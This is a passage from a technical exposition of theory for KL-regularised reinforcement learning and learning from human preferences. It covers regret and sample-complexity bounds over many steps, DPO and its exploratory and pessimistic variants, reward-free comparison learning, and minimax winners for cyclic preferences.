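Count the penalty as part of the reward, so that Vₕ^π(s) is the expected reward from step h onwards minus β times the KL divergences from π_ref at those steps. As before, Qₕ^π(s, a) is the reward for a plus the expected value of the next state. If we work backwards from the last step, each state poses a one-step problem with Q*ₕ(s, ·) as its reward. The best policy is therefore a Gibbs policy in every state:

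π*ₕ(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) · exp((Q*ₕ(s, a) − V*ₕ(s))/β), where V*ₕ(s) = β log Σₐ π_ref(a|s) · exp(Q*ₕ(s, a)/β).

The lemma follows in three steps, with all divergences taken at the state s.

1. The one-step identity gives V*ₕ(s) = E_π̂[Q*ₕ(s, a)] − β KL(π̂‖π_ref) + β KL(π̂‖π*).
2. By definition, Vₕ^π̂(s) = E_π̂[Qₕ^π̂(s, a)] − β KL(π̂‖π_ref). Subtracting this cancels the penalty and the current reward. What remains is β KL(π̂‖π*) plus the expected difference between V* and V^π̂ at the next state.
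3. Repeating this at each state the learner reaches, until the last step, gives

J_β(π*) − J_β(π̂) = β Σₕ E[KL(π̂ₕ(·|s) ‖ π*ₕ(·|s))], with s from dₕ^π̂.

This is the learner-state reading, and all of its terms are nonnegative. In *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Liu (2026) credits the discounted version to papers from 2017 and 2020.

In the two-token task, suppose π_ref picks each token with probability 0.5 and β = 0.2. The best policy picks *a* first with probability 0.79, and after an *a* it picks *a* again with probability 0.993. A learner that still follows π_ref has a gap of 0.22. Its first token contributes 0.04. Its second token loses 0.36 after an *a*, which happens half the time, so this contributes 0.18. After a *b*, both continuations have reward 0.6 and the two policies agree, so the second token adds nothing to the gap.

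The sum of divergences in the lemma equals a single KL divergence between the trajectory distributions of π̂ and π*. The probability of a trajectory under a policy is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the transition probabilities. The transition probabilities cancel in the ratio of the two policies' trajectory probabilities, so the logarithm of the ratio is the sum of log(π̂/π*) over the actions taken. Averaging this logarithm over the learner's trajectories gives the sum in the lemma. The gap is therefore β times the KL divergence between the trajectory distributions. For text, a trajectory is a response, and the lemma is the one-step identity expanded token by token.

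The trajectories of π* follow the reference distribution reweighted by exp(total reward/β) when transitions are deterministic, but not when they are random. The reweighting would also make transitions that lead to high reward more likely, and a policy cannot change transition probabilities. According to Liu, learning the reweighted distribution takes a number of samples exponential in H/β, whereas a polynomial number is enough to learn π*.

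If π̂ is the Gibbs policy for estimated values Q̂ₕ with small errors, the lemma gives a gap of about

(1/(2β)) · Σₕ E[variance of Q̂ₕ(s, a) − Q*ₕ(s, a) over actions a from π*], with s from dₕ^π*.

An error that is the same for every action in a state causes no loss, just as a constant added to the reward causes none in the one-step formula.

### Switching policies one step at a time

Zhao and colleagues' KL-LSVI-UCB extends their one-step algorithm to tasks with unknown transitions. At the start of each episode, it works backward from the last step. At step h, it fits a function to the observed values of rₕ + V̂ₕ₊₁(sₕ₊₁) by least squares, adds an uncertainty bonus to obtain Q̂ₕ, and computes V̂ₕ from Q̂ₕ using the formula for V* above. It then plays the episode with the Gibbs policy for Q̂.

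The usual analysis of such an algorithm bounds the gap by the sum of the Bellman errors eₕ along the learner's path. These errors shrink roughly as 1/√t, so their sum over T episodes is of order √T. Zhao and colleagues instead bound the gap by a sum of squared Bellman errors.

1. Let π̂⁽ʰ⁾ be the policy that follows the learner for the first h steps and π* from then on. Since π̂⁽⁰⁾ is π* and π̂⁽ᴴ⁾ is π̂, the gap is the sum of J_β(π̂⁽ʰ⁻¹⁾) − J_β(π̂⁽ʰ⁾) over h from 1 to H.
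2. The two policies in each difference disagree only at step h. Both arrive there by the learner's actions and continue with π*. Their difference is therefore the gap in a one-step problem, averaged over the learner's states, with Q*ₕ as the true reward and Q̂ₕ as an optimistic estimate of it.
3. By the one-step quadratic bound, this difference is at most E[(Q̂ₕ − Q*ₕ)²]/β under the learner's policy.
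4. The overestimate Q̂ₕ − Q*ₕ is at most the expected sum of the Bellman errors from step h onwards. The square of a sum of up to H errors is at most H times the sum of their squares. Adding up over the H steps bounds the gap by (H²/β) · Σₕ E[eₕ²].
5. Each Bellman error is at most twice a bonus, and the squared bonuses add up to order log T over T episodes.

The first two steps are the proof of the performance difference lemma that changes one policy into the other a step at a time, with the learner acting first and the comparator finishing. The difference made by each change is exactly one term of the regularised lemma, β E[KL(π̂ₕ‖π*ₕ)]. Zhao and colleagues call this a novel decomposition of policies instead of values, but the new part is applying the quadratic bound to every term. The final bound still contains Bellman errors, but only their squares.

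If Q* lies between 0 and 1, the regret is of order

(H²/β) · d · log(NTH/δ),

where d is the sum of the eluder dimensions of the function classes for the H steps, and N counts combinations of candidate value functions and bonus functions. The theorem assumes realisability, here that Q*ₕ is among the candidates for step h. It also assumes Bellman completeness for the regularised values, because the least-squares targets contain the learner's own estimate V̂ₕ₊₁, which may come from any candidate at step h + 1.

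Since d also grows with the number of steps, the bound's dependence on the number of steps is closer to H³. With H = 10, a dimension of 10 at each step, β = 0.1 and a logarithm of 25, the bound is 2.5 million, ignoring constants, compared with 2,500 for the one-step problem. If rewards can reach 1 at every step and β stays the same, the bound grows by another factor of H². One factor of H comes from the larger regret, and the other from the penalty being weaker relative to the rewards.

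The Bellman errors must also be smaller than in one-step problems before the squared bound improves on the plain sum. If every Bellman error is e, the plain sum is He and the squared bound is H³e²/β, which is smaller only when e is below β/H². For H = 10 and β = 0.1, e must be below 0.001.

For text, the multi-step analysis does not improve on the statistical guarantee of the one-step analysis, which treats the whole response as one action and has no explicit factor of H. But the multi-step algorithm is easier to run, because its Gibbs policy normalises over the next token instead of over all possible responses. The theorem matters more for agents that use tools or talk to people, where the next state is uncertain.

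### How Liu reduces the horizon factor

Some loss in H is unavoidable, and Liu determines how much in a simpler setting. The task is discounted, with H = 1/(1 − γ), rewards of up to 1 per step, and K state-action pairs. The learner knows the rewards and has a generative model, a simulator that returns a random next state for any pair. The learner draws N next states for each pair, uses them to estimate the transition probabilities, and returns the optimal policy for the estimated model.

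This procedure estimates every Q-value to within about √(H³/N), ignoring logarithms. Liu bounds the resulting gap at order H³/(βN), using the fact that the error in one state's value already includes the errors of the states that follow. A simpler argument squares the Q-value error, divides by β and allows for the same loss at each of H steps. It gives a bound of order H⁴/(βN) because it assumes the errors in successive states can all be at their worst together.

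Let f be the error in the Q-values, g the error in the state values, and ξ(s, a) the part of f that comes from the estimated transitions at that one step. Let κ(s) = β KL(π̂‖π*) be the loss at s.

1. By the regularised lemma, the gap is the expected discounted sum of κ along the learner's trajectories. Once the errors f are below β/2, κ(s) is at most 3/(4β) times the variance of f over the learner's actions.
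2. The error g is the value the learner would have in a task where each step pays ξ and costs κ, and f is the matching Q-function.
3. On any trajectory, the discounted sum of ξ − κ, minus g at the starting state, equals a sum of deviations. Some are deviations of f from its average over actions, the others of g from its average over next states. As in the inequality that Ren and Xie use for trajectory totals, these deviations are uncorrelated, so their variances add up. The variances needed in step 1 are among them.
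4. Up to constants, the sum of those variances is therefore at most the mean square of the discounted sum of ξ, plus smaller terms. That mean square is at most H times the expected sum of ξ². Each ξ² is about 1/N times the variance of V* at the next state, and along a trajectory these variances add up to order H². The result is H³/N.
5. Dividing by β gives a gap of order H³/(βN).

The full bound on the gap is the smaller of √(H³/N) and H³/(βN). The number of samples needed for a gap of ε is then of order

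K H³ / (ε · max{ε, β}),

plus a term of order KH. The two regimes meet at ε ≈ β. Above that point the penalty does not help, and below it the rate is 1/ε with the same power of H as without a penalty. For K = 1,000, H = 100, β = 1 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 10¹⁰ samples, against 10¹¹ for the unregularised problem. The H⁴ argument would give 10¹², so it would hide the benefit of the penalty altogether. It improves on the unregularised bound only once ε is below β/H.

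Liu also proves that no algorithm can do better, even one that chooses each sample after seeing the last, as long as ε is at most of order min{H, H²/β}. The hard task has a single choice between two loops. Each loop gives a reward of 1 per step and ends at each step with probability about 1/H, but one lasts slightly longer on average. With N samples per state-action pair, a learner cannot detect a difference in the continuation probabilities smaller than about 1/√(HN). A difference of that size changes the Q-values by about H² times as much, or √(H³/N). The regularised loss is quadratic in this change when the change is less than β and linear otherwise, so the same task produces both regimes.

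Simulations on the two-loop task agree with the theory. With H = 40, four values of β, and N between 100 and 30 million, the worst-case gap stays within a factor of 3.6 of min(√(H³/N), H³/(βN)). In the fast regime, with β = 1 and N = 256H³, the gap times βN grows as H^3.02 for H from 20 to 320.

The third power of H comes from states that a trajectory visits repeatedly. An error in a loop's estimated probability of continuing affects the value on every pass. When Liu unrolled the loops into chains of distinct states, the exact constant governing the large-N gap grew as H^2.06, compared with H^3.07 with the loops intact. The lower power applies to an agent whose state records everything that has happened, because it never returns to a state. It also applies in a finite-horizon task that treats each step's states as distinct, but there are then H times as many pairs to sample, so the total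 is again of order H³.

The theorem's constants are very large, and most of the simulated sample sizes are too small for it to apply. On random tasks, the exact constant was several orders of magnitude below H³/β.

### Fixed datasets and imperfect models

The regularised lemma averages over the learner's states, which is a problem when a fixed dataset covers only the comparator's states. Two Gibbs policies cover each other, but the bound on how much they differ grows quickly with the number of steps. If rewards can reach 1 per step, the Q-values at step h lie between 0 and H − h + 1, so the two policies' probabilities for an action can differ by a factor of up to exp(2(H − h + 1)/β). Over all steps, these factors multiply to exp(H(H + 1)/β), which is about 10⁴⁸ for H = 10 and β = 1.

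This factor appears in a bound from *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (Hao, Jiang and Qiu, 2026), for an algorithm that updates its Q-values after each recorded step without allowing for uncertainty. Setting β of order H² would control the factor, but with so strong a penalty the reference policy may already be good enough. It works better to subtract a bonus from each update, which keeps the estimates from exceeding Q*. The proof can then average the squared errors over the comparator's states, as it did with pessimism in the one-step case. This removes the exponential factor, and the algorithm needs on the order of H⁷SAC*/(βε) recorded steps, for S states and A actions.

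*Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) proves a bound of order H⁵S²A/(βε) for a learner that explores a finite task to find a good policy, when losses during exploration don't count. The table lists the results in each paper's own units.

| Work | Source of data | Order of the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | The learner's own episodes | H² · d · log(NTH/δ)/β (regret) |
| *Demonstration-Regularized RL* | Exploration before the final choice | H⁵S²A/(βε) |
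| Hao and colleagues | A fixed dataset | H⁷SAC*/(βε) |
| Liu | A simulator | KH³/(ε · max{ε, β}) |

Only Liu's bound has a matching lower bound, so the high powers of H in the other bounds may be due to the proofs as much as to the difficulty of the problems.

The horizon also magnifies errors that data cannot remove. Hong and colleagues drop realisability and completeness, and assume only that some candidate at each step is within ζ of the target that the algorithm is trying to fit. Their regret over T episodes is of order

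H²d/β + H³Tζ²/β,

ignoring logarithms, where the one-step version had Tζ²/β as its second term. For H = 10, ζ = 0.05 and β = 0.1, the second term is 25 per episode, although the total reward cannot exceed 10. The plain sum of Bellman errors would put the loss from misspecification at order Hζ, or 0.5. With an imperfect model, the squared bound is therefore useful only if ζ is below about β/H². Hong and colleagues leave open whether a better proof could reduce the power of H.

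### Comparisons over many steps

None of these fast rates has been proved for learning from human comparisons. Liu assumes known rewards, which are what comparisons are used to learn. Zhao and colleagues use numerical rewards, and Hong and colleagues list preference feedback as future work. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* proves fast rates from comparisons, but only in one-step problems.

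Some results cover comparisons over many steps, but at slower rates or for other objectives. Zhao and colleagues list two from 2024 that use a KL penalty, one by Xiong and colleagues and one by Xie and colleagues. Both need on the order of 1/ε² samples. *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* (2026) proves that a polynomial-time algorithm achieves sublinear regret on a broad family of smooth tasks, using one binary comparison per episode. Its regret bound is not a fast rate like those for KL-regularised objectives.

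*Demonstration-Regularized RL* comes closer, because it uses a fast rate inside a proof about comparisons. The learner first imitates n expert demonstrations, then fits a reward to people's comparisons of trajectories from the imitating policy, and finally optimises that reward with a KL penalty towards the same policy. In a finite task, the divergence between the expert's trajectories and the imitator's is of order SAH/n. The penalty therefore lowers the plain reward by at most about βSAH/n, so β can be as large as εn/(SAH) while keeping this loss within about ε. Putting this β into H⁵S²A/(βε) gives H⁶S³A²/(ε²n). The rate in ε is slow again because the target is plain reward, but the number of trajectories is inversely proportional to the number of demonstrations.

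When the transitions are known, the one-step argument itself extends to comparisons of whole trajectories. Fix the starting state, let e = r̂ − r* be the reward error, and let πᵤ be the best regularised policy for r* + ue, so that π₁ is the learner. Differentiating the gap with respect to u, as in the one-step problem, gives

J_β(π*) − J_β(π̂) = (1/β) ∫₀¹ u · Σₕ E_πᵤ[Aₕ(s, a)²] du,

where Aₕ is the advantage of πᵤ in a task that pays e as its reward. The squared advantages add up to at most the variance of the total error e(τ), because the deviations along a trajectory are uncorrelated. Hence

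J_β(π*) − J_β(π̂) ≤ (1/β) ∫₀¹ u · Var_πᵤ(e(τ)) du.

This is the one-step formula with trajectories in place of responses, and it contains no factor of H. If no total reward is off by more than m, the gap is at most m²/(2β). With maximum likelihood on M comparisons, the variance of e(τ) on the data shrinks as 1/M. The gap shrinks at the same rate if the data cover the trajectories of every πᵤ and the learner can plan exactly.

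That condition is hard to meet, since ratios between trajectory probabilities can grow exponentially with H. Unknown transitions add the errors that Liu analyses, and a learner without a simulator must also explore to reduce them. A proof of the fast rate for such a learner would have to control both kinds of error along the same trajectories, using only one preference label per pair.

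## Learning a policy directly from comparisons

The methods so far fit a reward to the comparisons and then optimise a policy against it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does both at once by using the policy as its own reward model. The Gibbs policy for a reward r satisfies r(y) = β log(π_r(y)/π_ref(y)) plus a constant for each prompt. Read in reverse, this formula gives every policy π an *implicit reward*,

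r_π(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)),

and π is the best policy for that reward under the KL-regularised objective. DPO picks the policy that makes the recorded answers most likely, which means maximising the sum of

log σ(r_π(y⁺) − r_π(y⁻))

over all pairs in which a person preferred y⁺ to y⁻. The constant cancels in the difference.

The three-part split of the gap replaces r* with r̂ and then compares two policies under that fixed r̂. DPO has no separate reward model to substitute for r*, because any change to π also changes r_π. Shi and colleagues therefore use an identity about pairs of responses, which they call a performance difference lemma.

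### The pairwise identity

Leave the prompt out of the notation again. The identity takes three steps.

1. The learner's KL penalty is the average of r_π over its own responses, so J_β(π) = E_π[r* − r_π].
2. The comparator's penalty is the average of β log(π*/π_ref) over its responses. This equals E_π*[r_π] + β KL(π*‖π), so J_β(π*) = E_π*[r* − r_π] − β KL(π*‖π).
3. Subtracting the first from the second gives

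J_β(π*) − J_β(π) + β KL(π*‖π) = E[(r*(y) − r*(y′)) − (r_π(y) − r_π(y′))],

with y from π* and y′ from π.

The right side is the expected error in the implicit reward difference between a response from the comparator and one from the learner. The identity holds in the earlier example of two responses with rewards 1 and 0 and β = 1, where a learner with an implicit gap of 0.5 picks the better response with probability 0.622 instead of 0.731. The implicit gap is 0.5 too small, so the right side is 0.5 · (0.731 − 0.622) = 0.054. On the left, the value gap of 0.028 and the KL term of 0.026 also add up to 0.054.

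Unlike Kakade and Langford's 2002 lemma, the pairwise identity treats a whole response as one action, contains no advantages, and has an extra KL term. It is closer to the three-part split. Since π is the exact maximiser for its own implicit reward, the optimisation error is −β KL(π*‖π), and the other two parts make up the right side of the identity. DPO therefore satisfies the two-term bound without a planning oracle.

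If we split a response into tokens, β log(π/π_ref) for each token is again an advantage, the regularised Q-value minus the regularised state value, both computed for the implicit reward. A DPO policy must therefore encode at each token how well the rest of the response can go, whereas a reward model only has to score the finished text.

### When a separate reward model helps

By the pairwise identity, DPO's gap is at most its largest error in any implicit reward difference. Some of that error can remain even with unlimited data. Shi and colleagues give an example with three responses, A, B and C, whose rewards are 1, 1 and 0. The reference policy is uniform, and the policy class forces the log-probability of C to lie halfway between those of A and B. Comparisons of A with C raise the probability of A and lower that of B. Comparisons of B with C do the opposite, so the two effects cancel and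 DPO stays at the uniform policy for every β. Two-stage training with an unrestricted reward model learns the true rewards and then finds the best policy in the class. At β = 0.1, that policy nearly always gives A or B, and its regularised value is 0.89, compared with 0.67 for DPO.

If the same restriction applies to the reward model instead of the policy, the outcome reverses. The reward model learns a constant, so two-stage training stays at the reference policy, while DPO finds the best policy. When both classes can represent the same reward differences, the two methods return the same policy.

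With limited data, two-stage training can have an advantage even if both classes contain the right answer. Shi and colleagues show this with a task that has two-token responses and d features per token. The direct reward for the first token depends on only k of its features, but the first token also changes the reward available from the second, and this change depends on all d features. Both methods are given the weights for the second token. A reward model scores the two tokens separately, so it has to learn only k nonzero weights for the first. The policy's probability for the first token must include the value of what follows, so all d weights matter.

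The table gives the order of each bound for M comparisons. The lower bound applies when M is at least of order d² log d.

| Method | Squared error of reward differences in the data | Gap in J_β |
|---|---|---|
| Two-stage, best fit using k features | k log d/M | √(d · k log d/M) |
| Two-stage, penalty on the sum of absolute weights | √(k log d/M) | √d · (k log d/M)^(1/4) |
| DPO, maximum likelihood | d/M | d/√M |
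| Lower bound for DPO | d/M | d²/M |

The reward-error column shows a clear separation for the best k-feature fit. The gap column shows one only when M is below about d³/(k log d), because above that the lower bound for DPO is smaller than the upper bound for two-stage training. Shi and colleagues cite evidence that effective reward models use 4.2% to 7.5% of their features. At those levels, ignoring constants, no value of M satisfies both conditions once d exceeds about 130.

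The slow upper bound for two-stage training comes from how the proof uses the pairwise identity. In the two-response example, the identity's right side was a reward error of 0.5 times a difference of 0.109 between the policies' probabilities. The proof bounds the probability difference by a constant, although it shrinks along with the reward error. In this task the two-stage policy is the exact Gibbs policy for r̂, so the quadratic formula for one-step problems applies and gives a gap of order d · k log d/M. This gap is smaller than DPO's lower bound, wherever that bound applies, by a factor of d/(k log d), which is about 14 for d = 1,000 and k = 10.

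The construction still favours the reward model in two ways. Finding the best fit with k features requires a search over subsets, which is impractical for large d. The penalised fit is easy to compute, but its bound is never below DPO's lower bound wherever that lower bound applies. The lower bound also treats the dense part of the first token's weights as unknown to DPO, while the second token's features supply it to the reward model. A DPO learner could also exploit the sparsity if it computed the dense part from those features and π_ref and subtracted it, but standard DPO does not do this.

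Shi and colleagues also compared the two kinds of reward learning on a 774-million-parameter model, using between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons about helpfulness or safety. As the number of comparisons fell, the separate reward model did better than DPO's implicit reward. This result fits the theory but does not show that sparsity was the cause.

### Optimism through the policy's own probabilities

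Exploratory preference optimisation (XPO), a 2024 method by Xie and colleagues, extends DPO to learners that collect new comparisons. For a general reward, optimism requires solving a planning problem inside the fit. With an implicit reward, the best achievable value has a simple form. Averaging the Gibbs formula over the reference policy's responses gives

β log Z_r − E_π_ref[r] = −β E_π_ref[log(π_r(y)/π_ref(y))].

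The left side is the best regularised value under r, relative to the average reward of π_ref. The learner can therefore be optimistic without a bonus or a planner, by adding a term to the DPO objective that lowers the log-probability of the reference policy's responses.

In tasks with several steps, log-ratios can replace rewards only if transitions are deterministic. The log-ratio at step h, multiplied by β, is Qₕ − Vₕ, which equals the reward rₕ plus the expected value of the next state minus the value of the current one. If the value of each next state equals its expectation, these terms add up along a trajectory to the total reward minus V₁, by the same cancellation as in Kakade and Langford's proof. If transitions are random, the sum also includes the differences between the expected and actual values of the next states, so the log-ratios no longer match the rewards that people compare.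 Transitions are deterministic in text generation, but not for a robot or an agent that waits for unpredictable replies.

XPO's regret is of order √T, but according to *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025), the bound contains factors exponential in quantities such as R/β, where rewards lie between 0 and R. The paper proves that exponential dependence is unavoidable when, as in XPO, one response in each pair comes from the current policy and the other from π_ref.

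Their hard case has three responses, with rewards 0, R and R − 2. The reference policy gives the two good responses with probability only 1/κ each. Nearly every comparison is then between a good response and the bad one, and the good response nearly always wins. The answers don't show which of the good responses is better, so the optimistic learner assigns both the maximum reward and chooses them equally often. With probability at least 1/64, the gap stays above 0.01 for

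min{κ, e^R/2} rounds,

provided that β is at most 1 and κ at most e^(R/β). For R = 10 and κ = 20,000, this is about 11,000 rounds. At β = 0.1, the actual loss in each of those rounds is about 0.93. If the reference policy gives good responses more often, the result is much weaker, since κ = 100 limits it to 100 rounds.

Drawing both responses from the current policy can also fail, as it does in VPO, a related method that measures optimism relative to a fixed policy. Suppose the fixed policy nearly always gives the best of three responses, and the learner happens not to try that response in the first round. The other two then look promising relative to it, and the learner keeps comparing them with each other, so it learns nothing about the best one. In Li and Yan's example, with R = 1 and β = 0.1, the gap stays above 0.5 for about 11,000 rounds with probability at least 0.16.

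Li and Yan address this by comparing a response from the newest policy with one from the previous policy, and by also measuring optimism relative to the previous policy. Their proof starts from the optimistic form of the two-term bound and does not break the gap into advantages. In each round, the gap is at most the error of r̂ on the reward difference between these two policies, plus a term for how well r̂ fits the data. Each new comparison is between responses from the same two policies, so a large error produces informative data.

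The resulting regret, for a finite set of A responses to a single prompt, is of order

(τ + κ^β · T^((β+1)/(β+2))) · poly(A, R, log T).

Here κ and τ describe how well the reference policy agrees with people. Whenever the reward of one response exceeds that of another by at least log τ, the reference policy must make the higher-reward response at least 1/κ times as likely as the other. In the earlier case with κ = 20,000 and β = 0.1, the factor κ^β is only 2.7.

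The exponent of T is 0.52 for β = 0.1 and 0.67 for β = 1, so a stronger penalty gives a slower rate. The logarithmic bounds for one-step problems instead improve as β grows, but they contain e^(2R) when feedback comes from comparisons. Li and Yan conjecture that no method can remove the exponential factor entirely without a slower rate in T. Their bound is polynomial in the number of possible responses, but it is still impractical for text, where that number is exponential in the length.

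### Pessimism with a fixed dataset

Reversing the sign of XPO's extra term turns optimism into pessimism. The learner then raises the log-probability of the reference policy's responses, which amounts to adding supervised fine-tuning to DPO. Liu, Lu and colleagues implement their pessimistic objective this way. But Huang and colleagues show that the resulting guarantee, unlike XPO's, requires a convex policy class, which language models do not have. Without convexity, the method can fail even if the data cover the comparator.

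χ²-preference optimisation (χPO) changes the penalty. Let coverage be C̄(π) = E_π[π(y)/π_ref(y)], which is the χ² divergence of π from π_ref up to a constant and scaling. If e is the root-mean-square error of reward differences on the data, then by the earlier inequality for single actions, the error in the estimated value of π relative to π_ref is at most √C̄(π) · e.

Suppose first that the learner has a separate r̂ and maximises its expected value minus β C̄(π).

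1. For any β, the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means gives √C̄(π) · e ≤ β C̄(π) + e²/(4β). The penalised score of any policy therefore exceeds its true value, relative to π_ref, by at most e²/(4β).
2. The learner's score is at least the comparator's, which undervalues the comparator by at most √C̄(π*) · e + β C̄(π*).
3. The gap in plain reward is therefore at most √C̄(π*) · e + β C̄(π*) + e²/(4β). Choosing β = e/(2√C̄(π*)) makes this 2√C̄(π*) · e.

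The bound no longer depends on the learner's own coverage, so single-policy concentrability is enough. The KL penalty cannot remove this dependence, because it grows only as the logarithm of the ratio while the possible error grows much faster.

χPO obtains this protection without a separate reward model. It replaces log z in DPO's implicit reward with z + log z, where z = π(y)/π_ref(y), and clips large reward differences. The logarithm remains because it lets a very small probability represent a very low reward. Take a response with z = 1 and another whose reward is higher by 10β. DPO makes the second response about 22,000 times as likely as the reference policy does, but χPO makes it only 8.8 times as likely.

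For M comparisons and a class of |Π| policies, χPO's gap is of order e^(2R) · √(C̄(π*) log(|Π|/δ)/M). The best β depends on C̄(π*), which is unknown. If β is chosen without knowing it, the bound scales with C̄(π*) instead of its square root. The theorem requires the responses in the dataset to come from π_ref.

Public preference datasets often violate this last condition because their responses come from many models, some of them proprietary. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) handles an unknown data policy with an ensemble method called PEPO.

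1. Split the dataset into L parts and train a DPO-style policy on each. The loss reduces the estimated reward differences slightly, with a larger reduction for pairs that people have compared less often.
2. Shift each policy's implicit reward so that its average on the rest of the dataset is zero, which puts all of them on the same scale.
3. For each response, take the lowest of the L implicit rewards, and output the Gibbs policy for these minimum rewards.

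Computing this Gibbs policy's normaliser is infeasible for text, but a trainer can still sample from the policy. One ensemble member proposes a response, and the sampler is less likely to accept it if the other members assign it lower probability. Sampling therefore takes longer on prompts where the members disagree.

For finite sets of X prompts and A responses, the theorem bounds the gap in J_β by the smaller of

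√(C̄(π*) · e^R · X · A²/M) and C* · e^R · X · A²/(βM),

up to logarithms and powers of R. Both coverage coefficients now refer to the unknown data policy. The second bound is the fast rate that pessimism gives in one-step problems. In the same finite setting, χPO's bound has A in place of A² but e^(4R) in place of e^R under the square root. PEPO's slower rate therefore requires fewer comparisons if A is below about e^(3R), or 3 million for R = 5. When A counts all possible texts, PEPO's bound says nothing useful, and Barla and colleagues leave open whether an extension to general policy classes is possible.

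With 1,000 prompts, 10 responses and δ = 0.05, the theorem uses an ensemble of 51 members, but two or three worked best in experiments with models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, since each member trains on only its share of the data. DPO's win rate against the initial model rose for a few passes through the data and then fell sharply, whereas PEPO's levelled off. With a Llama model, PEPO won 76% of comparisons at its best point, compared with 71% for χPO and 70% for DPO with supervised fine-tuning. With a Mistral model, the figures were 87%, 83% and 72%. These tests used responses from many models, which violates χPO's assumption, and a token-by-token approximation of PEPO that the theorem does not cover.

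### Comparing actions without any reward

DPO and its variants still contain an implicit reward. Zhang, Wei and Ying (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, estimate no reward. Their algorithm, BSAD, directly learns the best action in each state of a finite task, working backwards from the last step.

1. At step h, it chooses two actions to compare in a state s. It runs m episodes that take the first action in s and m that take the second. After that action, every episode follows the policy already learned for the later steps.
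2. A person says which batch of episodes has the higher average reward from step h onwards.
3. When one action has beaten every other with enough confidence in every state at step h, the algorithm fixes those choices and moves to step h − 1.

In the steps before h, a separate exploration rule directs the learner towards states it has rarely visited. The rule ignores rewards.

Comparing single episodes would not be enough, because the action with the higher average reward can lose most of the comparisons. Suppose one action earns a reward of 10 with probability 0.1 and a reward of 0.9 the rest of the time, while the other always earns 1. The first action averages 1.81 but wins only 10% of single comparisons. In batches of seven it wins 52% of the time, because one episode that earns 10 is enough to raise the batch's average above 1. In general, the best action wins more than half of its comparisons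 when the batch size is of order D²/Δ², where D is the largest possible total reward and Δ is the smallest loss from taking one wrong action and then playing optimally.

With batches of this size, the algorithm finds the exact best policy with probability at least 1 − δ after on the order of

S · A³ · H³ · D² · log(1/δ) / (Δ² · p²)

episodes, where S is the number of states, A now counts the actions in a state, and p is the highest probability with which any policy can reach the hardest state to reach. For S = 100, A = 5, H = 10, D = 1 and Δ = p = 0.1, this is about 10¹¹, ignoring constants and logarithms. A learner that explores first and then commits to the resulting policy has regret of order log T, if it sets δ = 1/T. Unlike the logarithmic bounds in earlier sections, this one is for plain reward. It comes from the fixed difference between the best action and the next best, not from a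 KL penalty.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that learning from human feedback is almost no harder than learning from observed rewards, but they assume that people never misjudge which batch of outcomes has the higher average. Wang, Liu and Jin proved that noise-free comparisons of single outcomes reveal only their order. Comparisons of batch averages can reveal more because a batch may mix good and bad outcomes, but annotators must then do the averaging, which requires judging how much better one outcome is than another.

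The proof only bounds the probability of a wrong choice at each step. It does not use the performance difference lemma, because a policy that is correct in every state has no gap to bound. But requiring the correct action in every state means that the number of comparisons grows as 1/Δ², even when the choice hardly matters. The comparator-state reading suggests a looser stopping rule. Each comparison already measures an advantage over the policy learned for the later steps, as in Kakade's backward algorithm. If no action in any state has an advantage of more than ε/H over the learner's choice, the total gap is at most ε, and the algorithm can stop without resolving smaller differences.

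## Preferences that no reward function explains

Nearly all the methods so far assume that people's answers come from a reward function, even when the learner never estimates one. But a group's answers can fail to fit any reward function, even if each member answers consistently.

### A cycle of three responses

Suppose 40% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, 35% rank them B, C, A, and 25% rank them C, A, B. A random annotator then prefers A to B with probability 0.65, B to C with probability 0.75, and C to A with probability 0.6. No reward function can match these majorities, because it would need r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A). A single person's preferences can also form a cycle. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who scores a robot on position,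 speed and stability, and prefers whichever behaviour is better on two of the three.

We can still fit a Bradley–Terry model to such answers. If each pair is compared equally often, maximum likelihood gives rewards of about 0.07 for A, 0.13 for B and −0.20 for C. If the reference policy is uniform, a policy trained on these rewards produces B most often at every β, and nearly always when β is small, even though 65% of annotators prefer A to B.

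### Policies that no other policy beats

Let the margin M(π, π′) be the probability that people prefer a response from π to one from π′, minus ½. Swapping the two policies changes its sign, and M(π, π) is zero. Without a reward there is no highest value to fall short of, so the gap measures how badly a policy can lose:

gap(π) = the largest value of M(π′, π) over all policies π′.

A policy with a gap of zero is a *minimax winner*, also called a von Neumann winner. It wins at least half the time against every other policy. If two players each choose a policy and try to win the comparison, it is a Nash equilibrium for both to choose this one, meaning that neither can gain by switching. A minimax winner always exists if policies can randomise. In the example, it gives A with probability 0.5, B with 0.2 and C with 0.3, and wins exactly half the time against each response. It gives B least often,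 although the reward model scores B highest. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) proves that neither reward-based RLHF nor DPO finds the minimax winner in general.

When Bradley–Terry rewards do explain the preferences between single responses, the response with the highest reward is a minimax winner. But when outcomes are random, the minimax winner may not maximise expected reward. Suppose one action always earns 1, while another earns 10 with probability 0.2 and nothing otherwise. The risky action has the higher average, 2, but wins only 42% of Bradley–Terry comparisons, so the safe action is the minimax winner. To avoid this, Colaço Carr and colleagues suggest using the log-odds of a preference as the margin. Under Bradley–Terry the log-odds equal the difference in reward, so the equilibrium maximises expected reward.

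### The chance of winning as a reward

The performance difference lemma needs a reward, and a fixed opponent supplies one. Choose an opponent ν, and let the reward of a trajectory be its probability of beating a trajectory from ν. The value of a policy is then its chance of winning, and Q-values and advantages follow as usual. Since ν wins half the time against itself, the lemma gives

M(π, ν) = Σₕ E[Aₕ^ν(sₕ, aₕ)], with (sₕ, aₕ) from dₕ^π.

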